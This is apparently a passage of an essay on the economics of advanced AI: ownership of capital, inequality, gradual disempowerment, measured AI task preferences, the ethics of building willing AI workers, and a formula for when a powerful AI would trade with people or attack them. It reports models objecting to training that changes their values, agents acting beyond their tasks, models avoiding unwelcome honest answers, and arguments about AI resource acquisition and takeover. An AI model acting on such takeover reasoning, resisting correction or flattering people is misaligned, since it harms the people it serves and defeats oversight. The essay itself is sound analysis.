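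People who prefer a concert may still choose a much cheaper AI film, as with art prints. Lowering ticket prices would only partly help, because even a free concert takes up the evening. Performers would need to offer something worth going out for, such as the company of other people in the audience.

Friends face a further difficulty because they meet only if both choose to. Suppose each of two friends wants to go out on 80% of evenings, independently of the other. Both are willing on 64% of evenings. If better entertainment at home reduces each one's willingness to 50%, both are willing on only 25%. Each wants to go out three-eighths less often, but their chances to meet fall by about three-fifths. They could avoid some of this loss by agreeing on a regular evening in advance.

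If the coexistence idea is right, people with more free time will spend more of it on each other. The Texas and Illinois trial provides little support for this. Participants recorded whom they spent time with, and the payments had only small, statistically insignificant effects on time with friends and children. But participants gained only an hour or two of free time a week, and most people around them were still working. The trial also ended in 2023, so it shows little about competition from today's AI.

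Extra free time could also make it harder for professional performers to earn a living, because more amateurs would perform. People with a secure income can learn an instrument and play in bars for free. The amateurs would have a purpose and their audiences would get the human company they want, but musicians who depend on their fees would have to compete with them as well as with AI.

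## Who owns the AI, and whether leisure costs people their share

People who play music in bars for free need an income from somewhere else. When AI does nearly all the work, that income has to come from property or from transfers such as a public dividend. In the house-building town with 9,700 units of compute, each of the 100 residents earns 0.75 houses a year from work, and the owners of the computers receive 2,425 of the 2,500 houses. What a resident lives on depends mostly on who those owners are (figures in houses a year, for a resident who is not the sole owner):

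| Who owns the computers | Income with work | Income without work |
|---|---|---|
| All residents equally | 25 | 24.25 |
| One resident | 0.75 | 0 |
| One resident, who pays a 10% tax that all 100 share equally | about 3.2 | about 2.4 |
| The AI systems themselves | 0.75 | 0 |

With equal ownership, a resident who stops working gives up only 3% of her income. With one owner and the tax, she gives up about a quarter. She is equally badly off in the second and fourth rows, but a human owner might still buy services such as piano lessons from people, and voters can tax him. AI systems that own themselves might buy nothing from people, and voters could tax them only while people still controlled the government.

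### Who owns capital now

Ownership today is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from property, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

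They expect the real figure to be even higher, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing. A cheap house contributes nothing to making computers or robots, and land makes up little of its price. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Ordinary savers also have trouble buying into young AI companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. In the discussion with Patel, Trammell is not very worried about this because he expects the leading AI companies to go public before long. Imas adds that it may not matter much who owns them. Most of the benefit of electricity went to its users, while social media platforms kept much of the benefit they created. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI could resemble electricity, and an ordinary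 index fund would capture much of the gain.

Trammell also points out that even small savings could grow into a large sum if returns are very high. At 30% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $190,000 in 20 years, though people who start with no savings would not benefit from those returns.

### Sharing the income or sharing the ownership

Restrepo briefly suggests that governments could redistribute the gains through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out its returns. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income ends up going to the owners of capital.

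Imas compares a universal income with two alternatives. A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum and taxes those who earn more. Like a universal income, it could protect people as soon as it became law. Universal basic capital gives everyone shares, which take time to pay off, and whoever chooses them could choose the wrong ones. For example, a government might buy everyone a stake in Anthropic, but the profits might go to an unknown robotics company.

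Even so, Imas worries more about people relying on government payments. Those who can't earn a living would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, who could cancel the payments. Shareholders have a property right, which is usually harder to take away, although a determined government could still do it.

Trammell separates how a government raises money from how it hands it out. It could collect a broad tax, for example on consumption, use the revenue to buy shares, and give them to everyone. He prefers this to seizing part of one famous company. Patel worries that a tax on capital would discourage investment, and that a wealth tax starting at 0.5% would gradually rise, as he says income tax did.

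### When others reinvest more

Even if everyone's stakes started equal, they would not stay equal. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because the machines the rich paid for also raised wages. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

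Suppose capital earns 9% a year. People own 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth and spend 7% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 2%. The other owners reinvest everything.

| Years | People's wealth | Others' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 148 | 86 | 63% |
| 50 | 242 | 744 | 25% |
| 100 | 652 | 55,290 | 1.2% |

After 50 years, people are about 2.7 times richer but hold only a quarter of the total. Nobody has taken anything from them.

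People lose their share by spending, however many hours they work, because wages are too small to matter in this calculation. Someone who doesn't work keeps her share if she reinvests all her dividends. If she spent everything, she would lose it even if she worked sixty hours a week.

If AI is property, the "others" are a small group of investors, and humanity as a whole still owns everything. If AI systems own themselves, humanity's share falls. A few people who reinvest everything could slow that fall without helping anyone else. If they held just 1 of the original 90 units, humanity would own 10% of all wealth after a century instead of 1.2%, but nine-tenths of that 10% would belong to them.

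The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If returns fell to 3%, as Imas's expectation of lower returns might suggest, and people's wealth still grew by 2%, they would hold 85% after 50 years, but they could spend only 1% of their wealth each year. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate treats separate questions as one, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Both affect the growth rates. The 9% is what remains after replacing worn-out machines, and a tax that discourages investment can also hurt people who don't pay it directly.

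A large initial share may also be less secure than assumed in the table. The English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its head start, because it owned the wrong kind of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect less such turnover after full automation, because AI systems would do entrepreneurs' work and existing owners would own those systems.

Countries could diverge in the same way. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and methods that make better use of their workers. If machines replace those workers, Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Trammell suggests that poorer countries invest abroad now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases of shares.

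### When a smaller share does harm

A falling share is harmless when people buy things that producers can make more of. If a robot-built table costs the same as before, people who are 2.7 times richer can buy 2.7 times as many tables, whatever anyone else owns.

Land is different. If everyone bids for a fixed amount of land in proportion to their wealth, people who could once rent 90% of it can rent only a quarter after 50 years. They would keep more if AI companies mainly wanted desert for solar farms. People who own their land can refuse to sell, but property taxes may still force them out. Suppose a homeowner's income grows by 2% a year, the price of her land grows by 9%, and a property tax based on that price takes 5% of her income at first. After about 45 years, the tax would take all of her income.

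Imas doubts that a land tax could raise enough for the redistribution he has in mind, but the tax could still secure people's access to land. If a government collected all land rent and divided it equally among people, each person could afford an average plot no matter how high rents rose. Rent is also a tenth of total income in Barnett's formula for wages and land, which would be a great deal of money in a very rich economy.

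Political influence depends even more directly on relative wealth. If both groups spend 1% of their wealth on lobbying, people outspend the others nine to one at the start, but the others outspend them three to one after 50 years. Votes do not depend on wealth, so people could still win elections. But if they lost the political contest, they could lose the laws that protect their property and transfers, and become poorer in absolute terms.

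### Bostrom's argument from evolution

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers an extreme case of this kind of competition. He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves as fast as they can get the hardware. Some, which he calls eudaemonic agents, value things like humour, love, games, art and conversation for their own sake. Others devote everything to acquiring resources and making more copies. If enjoyment uses up resources that could have gone into growth, the second group multiplies faster, and eventually almost every mind belongs to it, even if nobody wants this outcome.

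He describes two ways it could end. In one, the remaining minds are conscious but do only repetitive work. In the other, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nothing conscious is left, although the economy keeps growing.

Bostrom considers the possibility that dancing and joking survived evolution because they advertised health and ability. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort by letting others inspect them, so such displays might not survive among them. He also argues that individual restraint can't solve the problem, because those who hold back fall behind. Under some conditions, the only remedy is what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could tax or restrict the faster-growing minds. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

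The argument that leisure reduces one's share is strongest for minds that have to do their own work. A digital mind that spends a third of its time on art produces a third less. People who own AI can spend all day on art while their machines keep working, so they fall behind only by what the art costs. If they spent 0.1% of their wealth a year in the invented example, their share would slip from 90% to 89.6% in 50 years. Today, only very rich people could live on so little of their wealth.

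### Gradual disempowerment

While Bostrom's argument concerns who multiplies fastest, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines why institutions serve people. Economies, governments and cultures have always depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the institutions can't function without them. AI could remove the indirect influence and weaken the deliberate kind.

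People can lose influence over what happens next even if no AI system seeks power, through the combined effect of decisions that each make sense to whoever takes them. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. Families and firms stop paying for training in skills they expect machines to take over. Governments hand administration and defence to AI to keep up with their rivals.

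Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous through investments or public payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, though entertainment could still be abundant, because AI outbids them for land and energy or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use.

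A government that relies on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if it instead taxed AI companies and paid its citizens an income, it would lose that need and gain power over them. They compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A universal income could therefore solve the economic problem of a life of leisure by making people more dependent on politics, just when they had less power over it.

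Oil states are suggestive evidence. Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes. Pensioners get governments to pay them even though they no longer work, but they live among working voters who expect to retire one day. Neither example shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. The scenario also assumes that AI will keep progressing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in all arguments of this kind.

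### Ways to keep a share, or live with a small one

Property law can protect what people have, but it does not protect their share. In the invented case, the courts enforce every title perfectly and people still end up with 1.2%. A tax could slow or stop the decline, and so could a change in how people spend:

| What changes | People's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 1.2% |
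| Others pay 3.5% of their wealth a year, and people spend the money | 62% | 24% |
| Others pay the same tax in shares, which people keep | 71% | 56% |
| No tax, but people never spend more than they did in the first year | 68% | 67% |

If people treat the shares they receive like the rest of their wealth, their share eventually settles at 50%. If they receive cash and spend it, they live better at first, but their share keeps falling towards zero. This is another reason to prefer universal basic capital, provided people don't sell the shares.

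In the last row, people's share settles at two-thirds without any tax. They spend a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction of their wealth, so they reinvest a larger fraction as they get richer. Being content with a fixed level of spending would therefore protect their share. But people have so far raised their spending as they got richer, and new products would tempt them to keep doing so.

Taxes are hard to sustain unless countries coordinate. With the 3.5% tax, the others' wealth grows by 5.5% a year. In a country without the tax, it would grow by 9% a year and after 50 years would be about five times as large as it would be with the tax, so owners have a strong reason to move it there. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. Countries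 have found it hard to agree on even much smaller taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI systems may own, and having humans oversee critical decisions. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces income, the more firms and governments gain by evading it. Banning AI systems from owning property would also rule out giving them property rights as a way to keep the peace. If AI systems made all the decisions about people's property, people would be owners in name only, even under a strict ban.

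People could also accept a small share. In the invented case, they hold 1.2% of all wealth after a century but are seven times richer than at the start. Someone with secure land and a government that still answers to her may have no reason to mind, if she wants a comfortable life among friends. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards anything they value. How much that matters depends on whether people want only to live well themselves or also to decide how the rest of the wealth is used.

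## What AI systems would have to want

In the invented example of growing fortunes, people's share of all wealth fell to 1.2% because the other owners reinvested everything. AI systems that owned property might not do the same, since some might want nothing, be happy to help people, or prefer to spend their earnings. Their wants would also affect human pay, because an AI that works for less than a person needs to live on can take that person's job.

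### Four kinds of motivation

The lowest pay that an AI agent would accept for an hour's work is

*reservation wage = cost of the computer + value of the rest it gives up − enjoyment of the work*.

Suppose the AI can rent as many computers as it likes for $2 an hour each, including electricity. In an hour it can do a job that would take a person an hour, and customers will pay up to $10 for it. The result depends on what the AI wants (all the dollar values are invented):

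| What the AI wants | Reservation wage | What its earnings buy | Land and energy it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None (its owner accepts $2) | Whatever its owner wants | As much as its owner finds profitable |
| Useful work, which it enjoys at $5 an hour | −$3 | More chances to work | More and more until useful tasks run out |
| As many prime numbers as possible | $2 | Computers, power and land | As much as it can get |
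| A varied life, with rest worth $6 an hour | $8 | Art, company and time off | Depends on how it rests and what it buys |

A person who needs $7 an hour to live on could undercut only the AI that values rest.

An AI without preferences is equipment, so its owner sets its price and spends what it earns.

An AI that enjoys useful work would pay up to $3 an hour for the chance to do it, if it had the money. This would benefit customers but hurt people who want the same job. How much land and energy the AI would use depends on exactly what it likes. An AI that wants people to have what they need would stop once another hour of work helped nobody, and it would leave piano lessons to a teacher whose pupils want a human. An AI that likes the activity of working might keep competing for the teacher's pupils, or invent tasks that nobody needs. Developers might not notice the difference while there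 is plenty of useful work, because both motives then lead to the same behaviour.

The AI that wants prime numbers takes any job that pays more than the $2 an hour its computer costs, because the surplus rents more computers for its search. At $10, an hour's work pays for its own computer and four more hours of searching. There are infinitely many primes, so it never has enough, and it buys from people only what helps the search. If many such AIs bid the price of a computer up to $9 an hour, the lowest wage they will accept rises to $9, and the person who needs $7 can undercut them. But the AIs' competition for land and energy may also have pushed her living costs above $9.

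An AI that values rest would turn down work that pays less than $8. Like people, it might take more time off as it got richer. It could spend its income on concerts or conversation, though Imas sees no reason to expect it to prefer human performers. Its rest may also use resources that other people want. If it switches off, someone else can use the computer and the electricity, but if it explores a simulated coastline, it may use as much power as it would at work.

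Customers would also choose between AI systems. If one developer offered an AI that didn't care about rest, and could run as many copies as customers wanted, the price of the job would fall from $8 towards $2. Human-like tastes therefore protect people's pay only if every AI that can do the job has them, or if the law restricts the AIs that don't.

### Different tastes, same land

An AI that doesn't want what people want may seem easy to live with. Suppose a person wants flower beds and an AI wants solar-powered computers. Each owns 25 acres of wet land and 25 acres of dry land. They can swap the person's dry land for the AI's wet land.

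| Land | Before the swap | After the swap | Computers the AI could add on the person's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind suits only one use | 50 beds, 250 computers | 100 beds, 500 computers | 0 |
| Each kind suits one use better | 75 beds, 375 computers | 100 beds, 500 computers | 250 |
| All acres are alike | 100 beds, 500 computers | No change | 500 |

In the top row, solar panels are useless on wet land and flowers won't grow on dry land. The swap doubles what each side has, and the AI has no further use for the person's land. In the middle row, a wet acre can hold 2 flower beds or power 5 computers, and a dry acre can hold 1 bed or power 10. The swap still helps both, but the AI could run another 250 computers on the person's acres. In the bottom row, every acre can hold 2 beds or power 10 computers, so swapping acres helps neither side, however different their tastes are.

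Different tastes create gains only when each side can get what it wants from things that are less useful to the other. If an AI wants an acre where a person grows flowers, it could still buy the land with something it makes, such as medicine, and both might benefit. But that gain would come from the AI's skill at making medicine rather than from their different tastes, and the person would end up with fewer flowers.

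Computers can run in deserts where few people want to live, which is close to the top row. But power lines let a data centre use energy from distant land, as with the solar power from a reserve, which moves people and AI closer to the bottom row. Whether a powerful AI would then buy the person's land, seize it or leave it alone depends on more than the AI's preferences.

### Why most goals make resources useful

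An AI could keep wanting resources even if its goal were less endless than finding prime numbers. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. These tendencies follow from having any goal, because an AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it is more capable, still running and better supplied. Bostrom similarly reasons, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, that time, space, matter and energy can serve almost any goal by providing more hardware, backups and protection. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that an AI can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one matters less.

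Even a modest goal can lead an AI to want as many resources as it can get. Suppose an AI wants to keep one painting safe for a century, and the painting has a 10% chance of being lost. Each guard robot costs $1,000 and removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If the AI values the painting at $1 million and also cares about other uses of the money, the first robot is worth $90,000 to it, the second $9,000 and the third only $900, so it would stop after two. An AI that cared only about the painting would buy as many robots as it could afford, because it would have no other use for the money. Caring about other things, including what other people lose, would limit how much it buys.

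Some critics doubt that real systems would behave like this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) rejects the idea that a computer that wants to win at chess would threaten anything in its way, including people. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, which choose only among legal moves and cannot find out that more electricity would help. But an AI agent that can read about the world and rent servers could find this out.

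The argument also has gaps that its supporters acknowledge. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the earlier versions intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and try to put them in mathematical form. Mathematics can show what an agent with a given goal would do, but not which goals training produces. Omohundro expects the tendencies to appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which training might do by making an AI care about how its actions harm other people.

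AI agents sometimes acted beyond their assigned tasks in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the rare cases that internal monitoring found as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. Omohundro's argument does not require one, because extra access or computing power can also help with a task a person assigned.

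### What current models choose

Current AI models don't own property or earn wages, so researchers can't observe their reservation wages directly and instead offer them choices. Anthropic reported the task preferences of its Claude 4 models in a 2025 system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also includes a report on model welfare, meaning how well things are going for the model, if that question makes sense.

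The most detailed results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic offered the model pairs of realistic tasks and used its choices to rank 3,640 tasks. Opus 5 preferred beneficial tasks and avoided harmful ones, such as covert sabotage and harassment. It also preferred creative work, tightly constrained puzzles and tasks that let it decide the outcome. It tended to choose tasks of moderate difficulty over very easy or very hard ones.

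Anthropic also had models choose between a change in their own circumstances and being more helpful to a user. Opus 5 chose the change in 41% of these trades, compared with 14–39% for the other models. It most often chose to have a say in the development of its successor, to have Anthropic consider its notes on its own training, and to be consulted about versions of itself without safeguards. It chose changes related to continuity and relationships less often. It almost never accepted more than a brief annoyance to a person in exchange for any of these changes.

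These choices look most like a trained liking for useful work and a wish to be consulted. People could grant that wish with some staff time and very little land or energy. However, a model can only choose among the options Anthropic offers. Opus 5 also often reasoned that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic excluded all responses with such reasoning, the 41% fell to 26%.

Models may choose differently when they have to do the task they pick. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten developers under this condition. In one experiment, the model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same length of output, models usually chose the short version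 more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then used an AI to compose "leisure" questions that would elicit similar writing. When models chose which of two questions to answer, nearly every model preferred leisure questions to ones people had asked on Quora. Models disliked making ethical judgements and recommending products. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer might help. An AI with that preference would rather please people than help them, and its owner might not notice until someone needed to hear bad news.

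The models wrote an answer whichever question they chose, so "leisure" here does not mean rest. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time and tools such as web search, the more capable ones did more, and some drew fractals or read astronomy news. If future AI systems have free time of this kind, they will use electricity during it.

Writing quality may also explain part of the preference. An AI wrote the leisure questions, while members of the public wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Goldstein and Salib, who co-wrote the paper, have also proposed giving AI systems property rights, a proposal that depends on the systems having preferences stable enough to trade on. The paper's results are a start, but a model's preference for one task over another when both are free does not show that it would work for pay.

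Wang and colleagues describe a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to hire AI systems. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' work by offering them outcomes they had said they preferred, and found no reliable effect. A person who says she wants $100 will usually work harder to get it. If a model's stated preferences don't affect its effort, they are weak evidence of its reservation wage.

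### How much depends on the wording

Other experiments use games to measure how strong a preference is. Researchers tell the model to collect as many points as possible, but the options that earn the most points come with a penalty, such as shutdown. They then make the stated penalty more severe and see when the model starts to give up points to avoid it. A model that gives up 3 points to avoid a mild penalty and 8 to avoid a severe one behaves as though it dislikes the penalty. If the number of points it gives up varies at random, the results don't show a preference.

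Studies of this kind contradict one another. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, summarises several of them:

| Study | Finding, by Hung's account |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues (2025) | Preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models |
| Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) | Preferences were coherent in 10.4% of the combinations of model and category tested, and absent in 54.2% |
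| Trhlik and colleagues (2026) | Changing the context of use changed the rates at which models traded outcomes by a median factor of about 2.5 |
| Keeling and colleagues (2024) | Models responded differently to the same intensity in numbers and in words |

The last two findings are a problem for anyone trying to bargain with a model. If it would give up 10 points to avoid something in one setting and 25 in another, they can't tell how much avoiding it is worth to the model.

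The studies used different models, outcomes and wording, so readers can't tell which of these caused the disagreement. Hung varied only the format of the question, asking the same eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory, repetitive work and free time. One of the five formats asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked directly how much one outcome was worth in terms of another.

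In the data complete enough to analyse, 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences depended on the format, and the other 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data where the format had no effect, the format-dependent share rarely exceeded 36.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hung estimates that reliably measuring a model's ranking of the outcomes would take about 38 formats.

His study is a short, single-author project, and he had to exclude three of the eight models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers. It also measures only how models differ. If every model disliked repetitive work in every format, neither percentage would show it. Wang and colleagues found substantial agreement between models about which questions to answer, so models may share some preferences even if the differences between them do not hold across formats.

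Models can be very consistent within a single format, but consistency doesn't show that their answers are accurate. When Anthropic repeated its interviews with Opus 5 about 25 times for each of 41 questions, Opus 5 took nearly the same positions each time. Interviewers who pushed for positive or negative answers changed its rating of its situation by only 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. But Anthropic found that an earlier wording of its trade-offs had misled the model. Opus 5 had reasoned that it would refuse to harm a user anyway, so it could choose the benefit for itself and avoid the harm. After Anthropic rewrote the question to close this loophole, all the models it tested became less willing to accept harm.

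Researchers can partly check models' stated preferences against their behavior. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) did this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, using models' choices of conversation topic and their movements in a virtual environment. Stated preferences and behavior were reliably correlated, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others, and small changes to the set-up altered the responses. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare.

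### Whether training explains the answers

Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of the preferences they found. The models avoid tedious work, even though developers reward them for doing it because customers want to hand it over. There is also no obvious reason to train a model to dislike tasks from real estate, which ranked lowest among the industries tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that such preferences emerge without anyone intending them.

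But people complain about tedious work in much of what they write, and models could pick up the dislike when they learn from that writing, before developers train them to be assistants. To test this, researchers would need to compare finished models with the versions that had only learned from text, and Wang and colleagues didn't have access to those earlier versions.

Anthropic's interviews with an early version of Opus 5 and with the finished model suggest that later training greatly changes a model's answers. The early version's answers were more varied and sometimes incoherent. It often objected to training that would change its values, and overwhelmingly said that its continued existence should depend less on whether it made money. The finished model called its economic position precarious but not unjust, and declined rights close to those of humans. Anyone trying to find out what Opus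 5 really wants would have to decide which version's answers to trust.

In 74% of interviews responses, the finished Opus 5 model included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doesn't count this as evidence that training distorted the answers, since the model may have learned the caveat from text about AI. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, which discusses the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, concludes that the model appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Both views are hard to test, because a content model and a model that has learned to sound content would give the same answers in an interview.

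Preferences also change between releases. In Anthropic's July comparison, Opus 5 chose changes for itself over being helpful more often than any other model. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did so less often than most earlier models. If coexistence depended on AI systems enjoying useful work, people would have to rely on developers to preserve that preference in each new version, including developers who could profit from changing it.

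### The ethics of building willing workers

An employer has no practical reason to care whether an AI's liking for work comes from training, as long as it lasts, but the origin may matter morally. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that nobody has ethical doubts about switching on a washing machine. An AI without preferences may belong in the same category. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that people should treat all robots as property. She says that people own robots and determine their goals, and that treating the machines as human dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources. Her position suits AI that wants nothing, but it is less helpful if developers build an AI with interests of its own, intentionally or not.

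In *The ethics of robot servitude*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends building artificial creatures designed to want to serve, even if they are as intelligent as people. Critics usually compare this to engineering humans who want to be servants, which most people find appalling. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations that work for humans don't apply to robots. For example, someone might object that the engineering suppresses desires the person would naturally have had, but a robot has no natural desires to suppress.

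Part of the difficulty is that nobody seems worse off. Suppose a company builds an AI that loves sorting post. The AI can't complain that it would have been happier as a poet, because the company would then have built a different AI. If its life is good and its only alternative was not to exist, it is hard to say whom the company has wronged. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* also discusses the familiar story in which miserable robots rise up against their owners. Robots that like their work would not have that reason to rebel.

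Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that contentment is not enough. In their view, an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should also have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers would impose. They worry especially about AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators' benefit. The post-sorting AI, for example, might happily let its owner delete it to save a $5 storage fee. If its life matters as much as a person's, it values that life far too little. The company can't use the AI's lack of complaint as an excuse, because that lack of complaint results from how the company built it.

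A company could meet part of this objection by building a servant that refuses dangerous jobs and insists on courteous treatment. Bales (2024) objects on grounds of autonomy instead. He argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant wrongs it even if it respects itself, because someone else has chosen what it will care about so that it will serve them. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), another philosopher's reply to Petersen, also concludes that building obedient servants with human-level intelligence is unethical.

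Nobody chooses their first values, which is a difficulty for an objection from autonomy. Parents shape what their children care about, and some hope their children will help on the farm. But most parents also want their children to have a good life of their own, and children can grow up to reject farming. An AI that could reconsider its liking for post would be in a similar position to those children. An AI whose makers had ensured that it would never reconsider is closer to what Bales objects to.

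None of this applies to an AI without moral status, and nobody knows whether current models have any. Opus 5's estimates of the probability that it has moral status averaged 41% in automated interviews, but were 15–35% in longer interviews where it could read more about its situation. These estimates can't settle the question. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend caution when different theories of ethics or consciousness imply very different treatment of an AI.

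A cautious developer could decline to build such an AI, or could build one that is free to refuse work and change its values. That freedom is a risk for people who hope to live on what AI produces. In the example, the AI that would pay $3 an hour to work might come to prefer a varied life and ask to be paid $8 an hour, or it might become interested in prime numbers and start buying land.

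## When a powerful AI would trade with people rather than take from them

An AI that wants more land can buy it from its owners or take it. Thompson's superintelligence faces the same choice over zinc. Trade theory assumes that nobody steals, so people who hope to live alongside AI systems with their own goals need some other reason to expect those systems to buy rather than take.

An AI that cares only about its own goals would rather trade than attack if

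*T > pV − (1 − p)A − C*.

*T* is the value to the AI of all its future trade with people, and *V* is what it would gain by taking over everything they have. Its chance of winning a conflict with them is *p*. If it loses, it also loses its own possessions, which are worth *A*. *C* is the cost of the conflict, including whatever the fighting destroys.

Suppose trade is worth 50 to the AI, people's resources are worth 300 and its own possessions are worth 1,000 (all invented figures):

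| AI's chance of winning | Cost of conflict | Expected gain from attacking | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | −60 | Trade |
| 95% | 200 | 35 | Trade |
| 95% | 100 | 135 | Attack |
| 99.9% | 5 | 294 | Attack |

The AI gains the same amount from trade in every row, but it trades rather than attacks only in the first two. When it has a 95% chance of winning, halving the cost of conflict is enough to make it attack. In the last row, trade would have to be worth about 294 to prevent an attack, nearly the value of everything people own.

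An AI can also trade now and attack later. If its chance of winning is 80% today and will be 99.9% in ten years, it has reason to wait, so people can infer little from a decade of honest dealing about what it will do afterwards.

The formula also applies to people who command an AI that has no goals of its own, although most people have some moral objection to robbing everyone else.

### Paying for sunlight

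In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if it lost very little by doing so. He is replying to some enthusiasts for faster AI development, who argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because they would like it.

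People could offer to work in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a single Oreo for $77. Arnault would buy it only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to produce more of what the superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight itself.

That would take extremely valuable work. The sunlight reaching Earth comes to about 20 megawatts per person, enough to run a small data centre, while a human body runs on about 100 watts.

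Yudkowsky also points out that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes both sides will survive whether or not they trade. This doesn't hold for a horse that will starve if the farmer decides not to feed it.

His argument concerns an AI at the bottom of the table, which can take what it wants, lose almost nothing by doing so, and always use more energy. An AI that still relied on people to run its power stations and chip factories would be much nearer the top.

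### The freedom to refuse

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a follow-up post from September 2024, points out that Ricardo's theorem requires each side to be free to turn a deal down, a premise Yudkowsky's examples lack. The theorem needs this premise because it compares trading with being left alone. Horses never had that freedom, so according to the post, the theorem never applied to them.

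The post imagines an evil counterpart of Ricardo, whose model has the dictator of England conquer Portugal. The dictator still assigns each country work by comparative advantage. But the Portuguese must work for him or die, and whether they benefit depends entirely on what he wants for them. Specialisation can therefore be perfectly efficient and still leave one side with nothing.

Being useful to an AI may not protect a person from coercion. In the example with songs and reports, the AI gave a person 3 reports for a song that saved it 5. If keeping her alive took the equivalent of 1 report an hour and guarding her took another, forcing her to sing would take only 2. Her skill makes her more valuable both as a trading partner and as a captive. It protects her from being killed, but it protects her freedom only if she works much better willingly than under threat. That may be true of a researcher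 whose effort is hard to judge, but it is less likely for someone who does simple work that a machine can inspect.

### Trade and conquest in the Americas

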